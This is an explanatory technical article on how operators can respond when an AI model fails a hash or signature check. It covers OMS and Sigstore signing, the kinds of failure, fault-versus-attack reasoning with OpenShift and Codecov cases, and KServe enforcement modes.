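# Responding to a failed model signature or integrity check

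## What does it mean for a model to fail a signature or hash check?

An organisation that runs an AI model receives it as a folder of files. The largest files hold the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and smaller ones hold settings and the rules for splitting text into the units the model reads. Before a server loads the files, software can check that they are exactly the ones the producer released. It compares a short fingerprint of each file with a list of expected fingerprints, and it checks a digital signature on that list.

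The verifier is the program that checks a model's hashes and signature. An integrity failure is any result other than a pass: a file whose hash differs from the one listed, a signature that is invalid or comes from the wrong party, a missing signature, or a verifier crash before the check finishes.

The tools are recent, and their documentation mostly stops at the error message. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, a page of instructions for customers who run its packaged models, covers the steps from finding the right model version to running the final command. It notes that a mismatch makes the command exit with an error, but doesn't explain what the customer should do next. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) says that after a failure the model "may have been altered or is untrusted". Those are different situations,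 and telling them apart starts with knowing what the verifier compares.

### Hashes, manifests and signatures

A hash, or digest, is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from the bytes of a file. SHA-256, a common choice for models, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same hash, but changing even one byte gives a hash that looks unrelated to the old one.

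A toy model might consist of three files: the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text. The producer hashes each file and lists the names and hashes in a manifest. Between the producer and the server, one byte of the configuration file changes, raising the maximum input length from 4096 to 4097. A failing disk could cause this by flipping a single bit, or a person could do it with a text editor. The file keeps its name and size, and the model very likely loads and answers as before, so only the changed hash shows that the file is different. The hash values below are invented and cut to eight characters.

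| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the file on disk |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors (weights) | 9c41d07e | 9c41d07e |
| config.json (configuration) | 3fa8826b | e01b57c4 |
| tokenizer.json (tokenizer) | 71d2ee90 | 71d2ee90 |

A mismatch doesn't show how much changed or whether the change matters. Changing one number in a configuration file produces the same kind of result as rewriting the whole file.

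A manifest alone protects well against accidents but poorly against an attacker who can write to the folder, since the attacker can hash the altered file and put the new value in the manifest. A model signature makes this tampering detectable. It is a signature over the manifest that the producer computes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it matches the manifest. If an attacker edits the manifest, the signature no longer matches, and the attacker cannot make a valid new one without the private key.

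### Why producers sign the files as a set

A producer could instead sign each file separately. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, argues against this because a consumer would have to fetch several files and signatures and run several checks, and the files could get out of sync over time. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) adds that a user could combine the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another, and every signature would still pass even though nobody ever released that combination.

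The opposite extreme is one hash over the whole model. Checking any part of the model then means reading all of it, and models run to hundreds of gigabytes. A signed manifest with one hash per file is a middle option. As CoSAI explains, a verifier can hash the files in parallel and check only the ones it will use, which helps when a site offers the same model in several formats. For very large files, the manifest can hold hashes of portions of a file. When a check fails, comparing the files against the manifest can also show which one is wrong.

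A signature protects only the files that the signer listed in the manifest. The documentation of Sigstore's *model_signing*, the open-source library that most of these producers use, includes a harmless example that leaves the README file out of the hashing. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a more serious omission, in which a producer signs only the weights. An attacker can then alter the templates (the text patterns that software wraps around a user's message), and the signature still passes. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs blocks this attack completely, but the paper notes that open model hubs, the public sites that store and distribute models, rarely work this way. After either a pass or a failure, the first thing to check is therefore which files the manifest lists.

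### Two stages, and how each can fail

The common format for model signatures is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in June 2025. The signature is detached, meaning it sits in its own file beside the model, so the producer does not have to repackage anything. Red Hat describes three layers in that file. The innermost layer is a statement that holds the manifest and uses in-toto, a general format for claims about software. The next layer is a DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) envelope, which keeps the statement and its signature together. The outer layer, the bundle, adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate chain.

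According to the release notes for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the library first checks that the signature is valid, then hashes the model's files again and compares the results with the signed values. The first step also checks who signed the model. A mathematically valid signature can come from an unknown signer, so the operator has to specify which key, certificate or account to accept, as the library has no default. CoSAI puts the identity check before everything else and wants organisations to have a written deployment policy to check the signer against. A model can also fail that policy for reasons unrelated to its signature, such as having weights in pickle, a file format that can carry executable code.

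Only when the first stage succeeds does the verifier have a manifest worth comparing with anything. The toy model can fail in several ways:

| What happened | Stage one: signature and identity | Stage two: files against manifest |
|---|---|---|
| One byte of the configuration changed | passes | fails on one file |
| An attacker changed the configuration and edited the manifest to match | fails, the signature no longer fits | not reached |
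| An attacker did the same and signed the new manifest | fails, the signer is not an accepted one | not reached |
| Nobody touched the model, but the operator configured the wrong identity | fails | not reached |
| The signature file is missing | nothing to check | not reached |

A stage-one failure therefore comes from the signature file, the signer or the verifier's settings, and the model's files may be sound. hsiangjenli, in *[tutorial] Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* shows two ways to cause one without touching the model: delete a single character from the signature file, or tell the verifier to expect a Google login when the signer used GitHub. A stage-two failure means that an accepted party signed a manifest but the folder on disk does not match it. The mismatch can still have an innocent cause. IBM's *Signature verification* page for its Granite models tells users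 to make sure before running the check that the download tool has fetched the large weight files and that nobody has added, removed or changed a file in the folder.

Error messages do not always show which stage of the check failed. In Red Hat's worked example from April 2025, the user signs a Granite model, verifies it, deletes the configuration file and verifies again. The tool reports "Signature mismatch", although the signature is intact and the actual problem is the missing file. An operator who relied on that message alone would start by investigating the signer. Recording the verifier's full output and using it to identify the failed stage is safer.

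### Three ways to sign

OMS lets the producer choose the signing method, which determines what the verifier must already have and what can go wrong in stage one.

With a held key, the producer creates a key pair, guards the private key and distributes the public one. The private key can be an ordinary file or stay inside a hardware device. Verification needs only the public key and works offline. The private key can be stolen, however, and CoSAI points out that whoever obtains it can sign malicious files with signatures that a verifier can't tell from genuine ones. A bare key also doesn't identify its owner. When the organisation accepts a key, it decides which producer the key belongs to, and it should record why.

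A certificate names the party a key belongs to, and a certificate authority vouches for that link. The verifier starts from the authority's own root certificate, which is its trust root, meaning the keys and certificates it relies on to check whether a signature is genuine. The producer can then replace a key without every customer having to install a new one. A producer can also issue a certificate to itself, but then nobody else vouches for it, and Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage this. Theft remains a risk because someone still has to guard a private key for months or years.

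The third method does away with the long-lived key. It comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, which calls it keyless signing. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* sets out the steps:

1. The person or automated process that signs logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate tied to that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model.
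3. The signer signs the manifest, and Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record to which entries can only be added.
4. The certificate travels with the model, together with a proof that the log contains the entry, so a verifier can check the signature long after the certificate has expired.

Here the verifier needs an expected identity, such as an email address or the name of a build process, and the provider that vouched for it. It also needs a way to confirm that the certificate authority and the log are genuine. Sigstore's *Security model* describes a trust root that automatically distributes their keys and certificates to verifiers.

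Keyless signing leaves no stored key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the login account can still sign as its owner. The false signature then appears in a public log, which helps only if somebody reads it. Sigstore tells signers to watch the log for their own identity, but its monitoring tool was still in development in October 2025. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, notes that keyless verification has to reach Sigstore's public services, so a cluster with no outside connection needs held keys or certificates instead. A network fault can therefore cause an integrity failure under keyless signing that it could not cause with a held key. An organisation can control this dependency by running its own private copy of the Sigstore services.

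### A checksum is not a signature check

NVIDIA's products handle hash checks and signature checks differently. The company distributes models through its NGC catalogue and sells them packaged with serving software as NIM containers. According to NVIDIA, a NIM container automatically compares checksums (hashes) when it downloads model files, but the customer checks the signature separately by hand. To do this, the customer looks up the 64-character identifier of the model profile in use, finds the matching catalogue version in a file inside the container, downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, and runs the open-source verifier.

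The automatic checksum is useful for catching broken downloads, but a hash comparison is only as trustworthy as the source of the expected values, and here NVIDIA's own container does the comparing. The manual check is independent of the container because it uses a public tool and a signature that anyone can inspect. However, a customer who follows the instructions as written will download a fresh copy of the model and verify that copy. To check the files a running container has loaded, the customer would have to run the verifier on those files, or at least compare their hashes with the verified ones. Because "the integrity check passed" could refer to either check, an incident report should specify which one ran and on which copy.

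### Where a check can run

An organisation can run the check at several points, but a failure narrows down when and where a change occurred only if the operator knows where the model last passed.

- **At upload.** A model hub can verify a signature when a producer submits a model. CoSAI thinks this mainly helps the hub, since consumers should verify for themselves anyway.
- **After download.** This catches damage in transit and tampering at the hub.
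- **At admission to a cluster.** Many organisations run models on Kubernetes, software that manages groups of servers, and an admission controller there decides whether a workload may start. It sees a reference to the model and not always the bytes: in two of the four delivery paths that Kliukovkin analysed, the download happens after admission and nothing at admission can observe it.
- **Before loading.** CoSAI recommends a check immediately before the server reads the model from disk into memory, as close to use as possible.
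- **While serving.** A companion process can re-hash the files at intervals. Kliukovkin mentions a prototype. Such a process reads the disk, and would miss a change to the copy already in memory.

OpenSSF adds a check when a model becomes the input for another, for example when an organisation fine-tunes it on its own data. A bad file missed at that point becomes part of a derived model with different hashes, and no later check against the original manifest can find it.

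The time it takes is a weak reason to skip the check. Kliukovkin timed hashing on one cloud machine with a 140-gigabyte artefact, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. The download alone took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1 per cent to that time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53 per cent because the machine had to read everything from disk again. These figures cover only hashing. Under the keyless method, the signature stage also adds some network traffic, which Kliukovkin did not measure.

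### What a pass proves

A pass proves that the files in the manifest are, byte for byte, the ones that an accepted identity signed. As CoSAI states, it does not prove that the model is accurate, fair or safe. It also does not prove that this is the version the organisation meant to run, since an older release with a valid signature passes too. A bad model also passes if its signer published it by mistake or under an attacker's control.

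### How far signing had spread by late 2026

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed each of its own models in the NGC catalogue just before publishing it since March 2025, and marks these models with a "Signed" badge. Other companies' commitments are more tentative. IBM signs Granite models under a named company identity but calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. Red Hat's *Release Notes* for version 1.3.2 of its signing product list model signing as a Technology Preview, which means Red Hat does not yet fully support it. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) counts Google's hub Kaggle among the sites that have integrated OMS, but also describes the Kaggle work as a prototype and an experiment. The Sigstore library was itself still labelled "alpha" in October 2025.

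Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that producers sign their models, but that checking a signature when a server downloads a model was still a manual step. Kliukovkin's proposal to enforce this check automatically in KServe, a widely used system for serving models on Kubernetes, was still under review.

Many users never load the weights that the producer signed. They load a quantized version, usually made by a third party, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Its bytes differ from the original, so the producer's signature cannot cover it. The third party can sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this shows who made the file, not that the conversion is faithful. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, and found none that recorded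 enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it and compare the results.

There seems to be no published count of how many public models carry a signature. Outside NVIDIA's catalogue, an organisation that turns on verification today should probably expect "no signature found" to be its most common integrity failure. It can still compute a model's hashes when it approves the model and record them in the deployment configuration, which is called digest pinning. A later mismatch shows that the files have changed since approval, but pinned hashes can't show who created the original files.

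## Is a failed check an attack or a fault?

Most failures are probably faults, though nobody seems to have published a count for AI models. The verifier can produce the same output for an interrupted download and a deliberate replacement of the weights. The kind of failure still helps narrow down the cause, because each kind has typical harmless causes and usually one quick observation that helps distinguish them from an attack.

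The verifier checks the signature and signer first, then the files, and the categories below follow that order. No published standard seems to sort failures this way, and the last column is inferred from how the tools behave.

| Verifier's result | Common harmless causes | Attack with the same result | First thing to look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | nobody signed this version; a copying tool left the signature behind | someone altered the model and deleted its signature | whether the producer publishes a signature for this exact version |
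| Invalid signature | damaged signature file; wrong key or policy in the settings | someone edited the manifest | whether another model from the same producer passes with the same settings |
| Valid signature, wrong identity | typing error in the expected identity; new signing account at the producer | someone altered the model and signed it themselves | which identity the certificate names, and whether the producer has announced it |
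| Valid signature, but a changed, missing or extra file | incomplete download; edited, added or converted file; disk corruption | someone replaced, edited or added a file | which files differ, and their sizes |
| Verifier error | no network; expired trust root; crash | someone blocks the check and hopes that staff will skip it | whether a model that passed before still passes |

Public records of failed model checks are scarce, but there are better records for OpenShift, Red Hat's commercial version of Kubernetes. OpenShift checks signatures on container images (packages of ready-to-run software), and Red Hat's bug tracker contains reports of repeated failures. Most of the causes could affect a model in the same way.

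### No signature

The simplest explanation for a failed check is that nobody signed the files. Red Hat intends to sign its OpenShift releases and release candidates. But according to Red Hat's *4.19 nightly release images are unsigned and are failing CI*, the nightly builds that its developers test with may be unsigned, and automated tests that required a signature failed.

A signature can also get lost in copying. Customers whose clusters have no internet connection first copy a release into a private registry. Red Hat's *Multi-arch disconnected install (payload mirrored using oc adm release mirror)* traces a failed installation to a tool that copied the images but not their signatures. The omission caused no problems until OpenShift began checking these signatures by default in version 4.21. A model's detached signature file is just as easy to leave behind. In a Red Hat log from June 2024,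 the problem was that the setting for where to look for signatures was empty.

An attacker who controls the storage can get the same result by deleting the signature next to an altered model, as Kliukovkin points out. The operator should therefore check whether the producer publishes a signature for this exact version and, if so, fetch it from the producer and verify the local files against it. If they pass, only the signature went missing. If the producer never signed the version, pinned hashes are the next best comparison.

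### An invalid signature or an unexpected signer

An invalid signature may result from a fault in the policy used to check it rather than from forgery. Red Hat's *Enabling TechPreviewNoUpgrade Causes Image Pull Failures Due to Cryptographic Signature Verification* describes a case in OpenShift 4.18. When a user switched on a set of preview features, the system automatically created a policy containing a public key, and some of Red Hat's own release images then failed cryptographic verification every time. In another Red Hat ticket, the verifier could not read the signature file. The file began with a hyphen, which suggests that it held text instead of the expected binary format.

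The quickest test is to run the verifier with the same settings on another model from the same producer. If that fails too, the problem is probably the key or the settings. If only the first model fails, the operator can fetch a fresh copy of its signature from the producer and run the check again. If it then passes, the old signature file was probably damaged or altered, and the model's own files are not the problem.

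When the signature is valid but belongs to someone unexpected, a typing error is worth ruling out first. IBM's instructions for Granite give the signing address in lower case in the text but with two capital letters in the command, and a verifier that does case-sensitive comparison would accept only one of them. The producer may also have moved to a new account. But an attacker who signs an altered model with their own account causes the same failure, so the operator should check the identity in the certificate against something the producer has published, preferably not the page that served the model, since whoever replaced the model may have been able to edit that page too.

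An attacker who controls the storage can swap in an older release, or a different model by the same signer, and the signature will still pass. Kliukovkin therefore proposes that the policy also name the expected model and, where possible, its version. A pinned hash catches the swap too. A mismatch can also be harmless, as when a download address always points to the producer's latest version and the files change with each update. In both cases the files will match some genuine release. Updates normally move the version forward, so an unrequested older release is more suspicious than a newer one.

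### A changed, missing or extra file

This kind of failure has the most ordinary explanations, and file sizes are enough to identify several of them.

Many model repositories use Git LFS (Large File Storage), an extension of the version-control program Git that stores big files elsewhere and leaves a short text file, or pointer, in their place. Someone who downloads the repository without the extension gets a pointer of a hundred-odd bytes instead of the weights. To prevent this, IBM's instructions include three Git LFS commands that fetch the real files before the check.

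Downloads can also stop early. GridPP's *File Integrity Testing*, from the British computing grid for particle physics, reports that the most common truncated file is an empty one, which the system created but never started to fill. An attacker who wants people to use an altered model has little reason to deliver an empty file.

An extra file can cause a failure even when every original file is intact. A Git download creates a .git folder that the producer never signed, so IBM's command makes the verifier ignore it. The documentation of Sigstore's library treats any difference between the two manifests as proof that "the model integrity was compromised", but that conclusion is too strong when the only difference is a stray folder. An unexpected script is more worrying than an unexpected README, because some serving software can run Python code from a model's folder.

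Failed checks on templates and configuration files are the hardest to judge. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, people on open model hubs treat these files as ordinary editable code and often change or add them after signing. If the manifest covers them, every such edit will make the check fail. Most edits will be innocent, but the attack in that paper is hidden in the template. These are short text files, so a person can usually read the difference between two versions in minutes.

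### Converted models

Somebody may have deliberately converted the weights, for example by quantizing them. Even loading a model and saving it again can rearrange the file without changing any weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each transformation requires new hashes and a new signature. A team that keeps the old signature will therefore get a failure.

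Two conversions of the same weights can differ even when nobody has tampered with them. Liu and Tsai quantized a 1.5-billion-parameter model with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. They used the same release on an Apple machine and on a Linux machine with an x86 processor. Ten repeated runs on each machine gave identical files, but the files differed between the machines for three of the four formats they tried.

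The difference came from rounding. When a processor multiplies two numbers and adds a third, it can round once at the end or after each step, depending on how the code was compiled. Quantization groups the weights into blocks and searches for the best scale for each block. Where two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and so change the stored weights. Liu and Tsai turned off the compiler setting that merges the two operations, and all four formats then matched. The effect on quality was negligible. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the setting off and 10.744 with the default.

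An organisation that quantizes a model on two machines and compares the hashes can therefore get a mismatch with no broken part and no attacker. Ignoring small differences isn't safe, though. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights could be indistinguishable from the normal variation between machines, and a targeted edit to the embedding (the table that turns text units into numbers) was undetectable with their statistics. It is more useful to find out whether anyone in the organisation converted the model, and on which machine. Repeating the conversion there with the same program and inputs should give the same weights, byte for byte.

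### How often hardware corrupts a file

Disks sometimes change data without reporting an error, but the best measurements are old. *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, by Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, covers 1.53 million disks over 41 months from January 2004. At least one block no longer matched its checksum on 0.86 per cent of "nearline" disks, the less expensive type, and on 0.065 per cent of enterprise disks. The median affected disk had three bad blocks and the worst had 33,000, and the bad blocks were often next to each other. These storage systems kept their own checksums and could usually repair the damage, so only a fraction would have reached anyone's files.

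*CERN's data corruption research* (StorageMojo, 2007) reports that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, checked 33,700 whole files and found that 22 had become corrupted, or about 1 in 1,500.

Newer figures are hard to find, so any present-day corruption rate for model files would be a guess. The Eclectic Light Company's *Should we take bit rot seriously?* (2020) found no robust study of current storage media, and *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) still relies on the CERN work and the 2004–2007 disk data.

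Long-distance transfers seem to go wrong more often. *Design and Evaluation of a Simple Data Interface for Efficient Data Transfer* (2020) cites a study of transfers between 2014 and 2017 that recorded at least one checksum failure per 1.26 terabytes. At that rate, about one in nine downloads of a 140-gigabyte model would fail. According to the paper, the figure is probably too high because it includes files that somebody changed during the transfer.

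The standard remedy is to try again. *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (2025) explains that Globus, a service research laboratories use to move large datasets, computes a checksum at both ends and repeats the transfer if they differ. In 2022, Globus copied 7.3 petabytes of climate data from one US laboratory to two others. *Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication of 7.3 Petabytes* (2024) reports 4,086 faults in 3,881 transfers, including wrong permissions and network failures as well as corruption. Only 1,069 of the transfers had any faults, and one had 410. Most faults went away on a retry. Clustering like this is a useful clue when a model check fails, because if several unrelated files fail on one machine or network route, the equipment is the likely cause.

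### Verifier errors

A verifier that crashes or can't reach its trust root provides no evidence for or against the model. A crash can have an ordinary cause, such as a lack of memory. While Kliukovkin was timing downloads, the component that fetches models ran out of memory on a 140-gigabyte artefact, and the system kept killing it until Kliukovkin quadrupled its memory limit. Kliukovkin's proposed signature check would run inside that component, so it would stop whenever the component was killed.

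A faulty processor could also compute the wrong hash for an intact file. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites an analysis by Meta that found silent data corruption on roughly 1 in 1,000 of its machines. Hashing the file again on a second machine is an easy way to rule this out.

An attacker might cause a verifier error on purpose, for example by blocking the connection to the trust root, hoping that staff will turn off the check to get the service running. If a model that passed last week now gives the same error, the problem is in the verifier or the network rather than in one model's files. The new model is still unchecked, so the operator has to run the check again once the verifier works. Tampering with the verifier is a separate problem, because its passes can't be trusted either.

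### OpenShift, February 2026: the signatures were missing

Two incidents from outside AI, the first involving container images and the second a short script, show how differently these failures can turn out.

On 8 February 2026, automated tests of a new nightly build of OpenShift began to fail. Red Hat's engineers collected the failures in a ticket, *Mass failures in install and testing due to SignatureValidationFailed*. Most of the detail in the ticket comes from an AI-written analysis. In both test runs that the analysis covers, the error was that the cluster's policy required a signature and none existed.

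The first run tried to install a cluster on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Three control machines needed an image before they could start, and each tried to download it about every 1.5 seconds from 01:11 to 01:57 UTC. They logged about 5,784 errors, and the cluster never started. Retrying can fix a damaged download, but not a missing signature.

The second run upgraded a cluster on physical servers. The upgrade succeeded, and existing pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs) kept running because the machines had stored copies of their images. New pods that needed the new images could not start. The analysis counted 62 affected pods on five of the six machines. In testing, 104 of 3,863 end-to-end tests and 112 of 2,223 monitoring tests failed.

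The image registry was reachable and working, so the analysis ruled out a registry outage. The remaining possibilities were that the signature store was down or that the process that signs new builds had failed. The engineer who opened the ticket noted that the problem seemed to have gone away about a day and a half earlier.

A fault is more likely than an attack. The same error appeared on two unrelated platforms and affected several images from one build. The machines also requested each image by its SHA-256 hash, so swapping in different bytes at the registry would have caused a different error. But the hash came from the build itself, and without a signature there was no independent evidence of who had made the build. The analysis does not rule out an attack on the signing process.

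The error came back within weeks. Red Hat's *Agent jobs using nightly's are failing due to sigstore* reports missing signatures on nightly builds from 5 March 2026, while builds from a different stream worked. As a workaround, the engineer suggested disabling the signature policy for those tests. That is reasonable for a throwaway test cluster, but in production it would remove the check when it is needed.

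### Codecov, 2021: the mismatch was an attack

Codecov sells a service that measures how much of a program's code its tests run. Its customers ran a script called the Bash Uploader inside their automated build systems, which often held passwords and access keys. Many of those systems downloaded the script from Codecov's site.

Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* traces the breach to a mistake in building one of the company's public Docker images, which left a storage key in one of the image's layers. The attacker extracted the key and used it to change the script stored in Google Cloud Storage. One added line sent each build system's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys, to a server outside Codecov.

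According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), the changes began on 31 January 2021. On the morning of 1 April, a customer found that the SHA-256 hash of a downloaded copy of the script differed from the one on GitHub and emailed the company. Codecov repaired the script that day and told customers publicly on 15 April. CISA's *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021), a notice from the US government's cybersecurity agency, repeats these dates from Codecov's account. On 29 April, the company began showing affected customers which of their variables might have leaked.

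The comparison worked because the stolen key gave access to the script's storage but not to the expected hash, which was on GitHub. Even so, the attack lasted 60 days before anyone reported a mismatch. Codecov admits it had never properly documented the check, which may be why so few people did it.

Codecov counted 108 separate windows during which the attacker's altered script was live. A customer who saw a mismatch and downloaded the script again might have received a clean copy and concluded that the first download had gone wrong. Similarly, a successful retry of a model download is weak evidence of a fault unless somebody keeps the first copy and finds out how it differs. A broken download could explain a copy that ends halfway through the weights, but not a complete, working file with one new line in it.

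### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how most failures can be faults while each one still needs investigation. Every rate in the following example is invented. Suppose that an attacker has tampered with 1 model delivery in 10,000, that the check catches all of these, and that 1 in 100 of the untouched deliveries fails for some harmless reason. Then:

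P(attack | failure) = (0.0001 × 1) / (0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0099

A million deliveries would include 100 attacks and 9,999 harmless failures, so about 99 per cent of failures would be faults. But a failed check raises the probability of an attack roughly a hundredfold, from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent.

Whether to investigate a 1 per cent chance of an attack depends on the costs. If ruling out an attack costs $1,000 in staff time, and serving a tampered model would cost $1 million, then ignoring a failure has an expected cost of about $10,000. Investigating is cheaper, even though it will find no attack 99 times out of 100.

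The first observation can greatly raise or lower the odds of an attack. Suppose there are about 10,000 harmless failures for every 100 attacks, and the weights file is empty in 1 in 5 harmless failures but only 1 in 1,000 attacks. If the file is empty, that leaves about 2,000 harmless cases against 0.1 of an attack, or odds of 20,000 to 1 that the failure is harmless. Suppose instead that every file matches except one template, which has a few new lines. If half of all attacks look like this but only 1 in 50 harmless failures do, there are 50 attacks against 200 harmless cases. The probability of an attack is then 20 per cent, high enough that few organisations would assume a fault and reload the model.

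An attacker can also read the table of harmless causes and choose a method that resembles a common one. For example, deleting a signature is easy and looks like an oversight. A "no signature" result is therefore less reassuring than its frequency suggests, which is a good reason to fetch the missing signature instead of assuming it never existed.

The calculation also changes when the signing system breaks down. If every delivery fails, as happened with the new images in OpenShift's Azure test, then a million deliveries give a million failures, of which 100 are attacks. The probability that a failure is an attack is then 0.01 per cent, the same as before the check, because a check that fails every model can't distinguish the tampered ones. A tampered model would fail with the same message as all the others, and staff who switched the check off to restore service would let it in. Pinned hashes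 from an earlier approval still work, since comparing them doesn't depend on the signatures.

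## What should the serving system do when the check fails?

In most cases the server should fail closed, which means refusing to load the model unless the check explicitly passes. A system that fails open serves the model, perhaps with a warning, even when the check fails or can't finish.

A missing signature or a crashed verifier is harder to judge than a changed weights file because neither is evidence against the model, so operators may be tempted to load it anyway. Kliukovkin counts both as failures because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. A system that accepts unsigned models would then start an altered model without the attacker having to forge anything. An attacker could also get past a system that ignores verifier errors by blocking its connection to the trust root.

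Careless programming can also make a system fail open. A start-up script that stops only when the verifier prints "mismatch" will start the model if the verifier runs out of memory and prints nothing. A script that continues only when the verifier exits with a success code will stop whether the verifier finds a mismatch or runs out of memory.

General guidance leaves the response to the organisation. Control SI-7 from NIST, the US standards agency, lets it choose whether to shut the system down, restart it or take other measures. CoSAI wants the model's consumer to decide which trust policies to enforce, arguing that this makes it easier to react to a supply chain compromise. Someone therefore has to choose the response before the first failure.

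### Enforce and warn modes in the KServe proposal

Kliukovkin's proposal for KServe seems to be the most detailed public design for this choice. When KServe starts a new copy of a model server, a component called the storage initializer first downloads the model. It runs as an init container, so Kubernetes won't start the main program until the initializer has finished successfully. Kliukovkin would put the check inside the initializer because no other part of KServe handles every byte of a downloaded model. The model's configuration would hold an expected hash, a signature policy or both.

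In enforce mode, any result other than a pass makes the initializer exit with an error, and the pod never starts serving. In warn mode, the pod starts anyway, and KServe reports the failure as a status message, an event and a metric. Kliukovkin treats warn mode as a temporary state for organisations moving existing models over, and says it gives no integrity guarantee. An altered model in warn mode takes users' requests as soon as it has loaded, so if the check fails at 11 p.m. and nobody reads the alert until 8 a.m., the model will have been serving for nine hours.

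The mode would have a default for the whole cluster, and each namespace (a section of the cluster, often belonging to one team) could have its own setting. A platform team could then turn on enforcement one team at a time. Only people with cluster-wide permissions could change a namespace's setting, since a careless team could otherwise switch to a weaker mode without anyone noticing. The design assumes that the configuration is secure but that the storage and the network may not be, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who can rewrite the configuration and remove the check.

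Kliukovkin limits the proposal to models that Kubernetes can't check earlier, at admission. KServe has four ways to deliver a model:

| How the model arrives | What downloads it | Can an admission check tie the approved reference to the delivered bytes? |
|---|---|---|
| As a container image running beside the server | the container runtime | yes |
| As a container image mounted as a read-only volume | Kubernetes and the container runtime | yes |
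| As a container image that the initializer unpacks (under review in July 2026) | the storage initializer | no |
| As loose files from a storage bucket or model hub | the storage initializer | no |

The "yes" rows require the pod's description to name the image by its hash. Admission software can approve that hash, and the container runtime then delivers the matching content. With loose files, which are the usual way to deliver models, admission software could approve what it finds at an address, but the files there could change before the download begins.

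Even in the "yes" rows, admission tools need custom configuration to find the reference to a mounted image. *How OCI Artifacts Will Drive Future AI Use Cases* (2025), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, says that signature validation was not yet fully supported for OCI artifacts, the wider family of packages that use the container-image format.

Admission software can also refuse a model for reasons unrelated to integrity. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a cluster that refused a signed model because of its licence. The refusal message should include the rule that applied, because otherwise staff may look for an attacker when the problem is legal.

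In enforce mode, an attacker who controls the storage can stop new replicas from starting by deleting the signature. Kliukovkin openly accepts this risk as the right trade-off. The risk is probably smaller than it sounds, because someone who can delete the signature can usually delete the model too, which would stop new replicas from starting under any policy. Accidental loss of the signature is a bigger worry, because it would now cause an outage where previously it had no effect.

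The proposal was still under review in July 2026, and there seems to be no public record of KServe adopting it since. As a precedent, KServe had already merged support for encrypted models, which the same initializer decrypts before the server starts.

### What enforcement adds to start-up time

The hashing times mentioned earlier are medians from tests that Kliukovkin ran on a rented Amazon server with eight virtual processors, 32 gigabytes of memory and a disk limited to 125 mebibytes per second. The test files were mostly random data, which compresses about as badly as real weights. They came from a storage program on the same machine, so internet speed didn't affect the results.

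| Size of model | Download only | Hash during the download | Hash in a separate pass afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s (+0.05%) | 203.6 s (+7.0%) |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s (difference under 0.1%) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

Hashing during the download adds almost no time because one processor core computes SHA-256 much faster than the data arrives. A separate pass over 14 gigabytes is also fairly quick, since the operating system can still hold the files in memory. A 140-gigabyte model doesn't fit in 32 gigabytes of memory, and rereading it took about 20 minutes. The percentages would differ on a faster disk.

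Kliukovkin concludes that enforce mode should hash during the download. Hashing afterwards takes an extra 20 minutes, but it can also catch a faulty write because it reads what the disk stored. An organisation that distrusts its disks might reasonably accept the delay.

### Sigstore's model validation operator

An organisation that doesn't want to wait for KServe can try Sigstore's operator, a Kubernetes add-on that automatically adds a model check to pods. According to Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, staff create a resource that names the model's folder, the signature file and the accepted signer, then label each pod that needs the check. When Kubernetes creates a labelled pod, the operator inserts an init container that runs the verifier. If verification fails, the init container exits with an error and the pod does not start.

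Kubernetes normally routes requests only to pods that are marked ready, so a pod that fails this check never receives any. Users may notice nothing as long as older replicas can handle the traffic. In an ordinary rolling update, Kubernetes keeps most of the old replicas until new ones are ready, so a bad release stalls while the old version keeps serving. A service that shuts down all its replicas when idle has no old ones to fall back on, so its next user will wait or get an error.

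Sigstore's README, *Model Validation Controller*, also describes a continuous mode for the operator, in which the verifier stays in the pod as a sidecar (a helper container that runs alongside the main program) and repeats the check at a set interval. If a later check fails, the sidecar logs the error and keeps running, but its readiness probe, the test that tells Kubernetes whether a container can take traffic, reflects the failure. Kubernetes counts a pod as ready only when all its containers are ready, so it should stop routing new requests to that pod.

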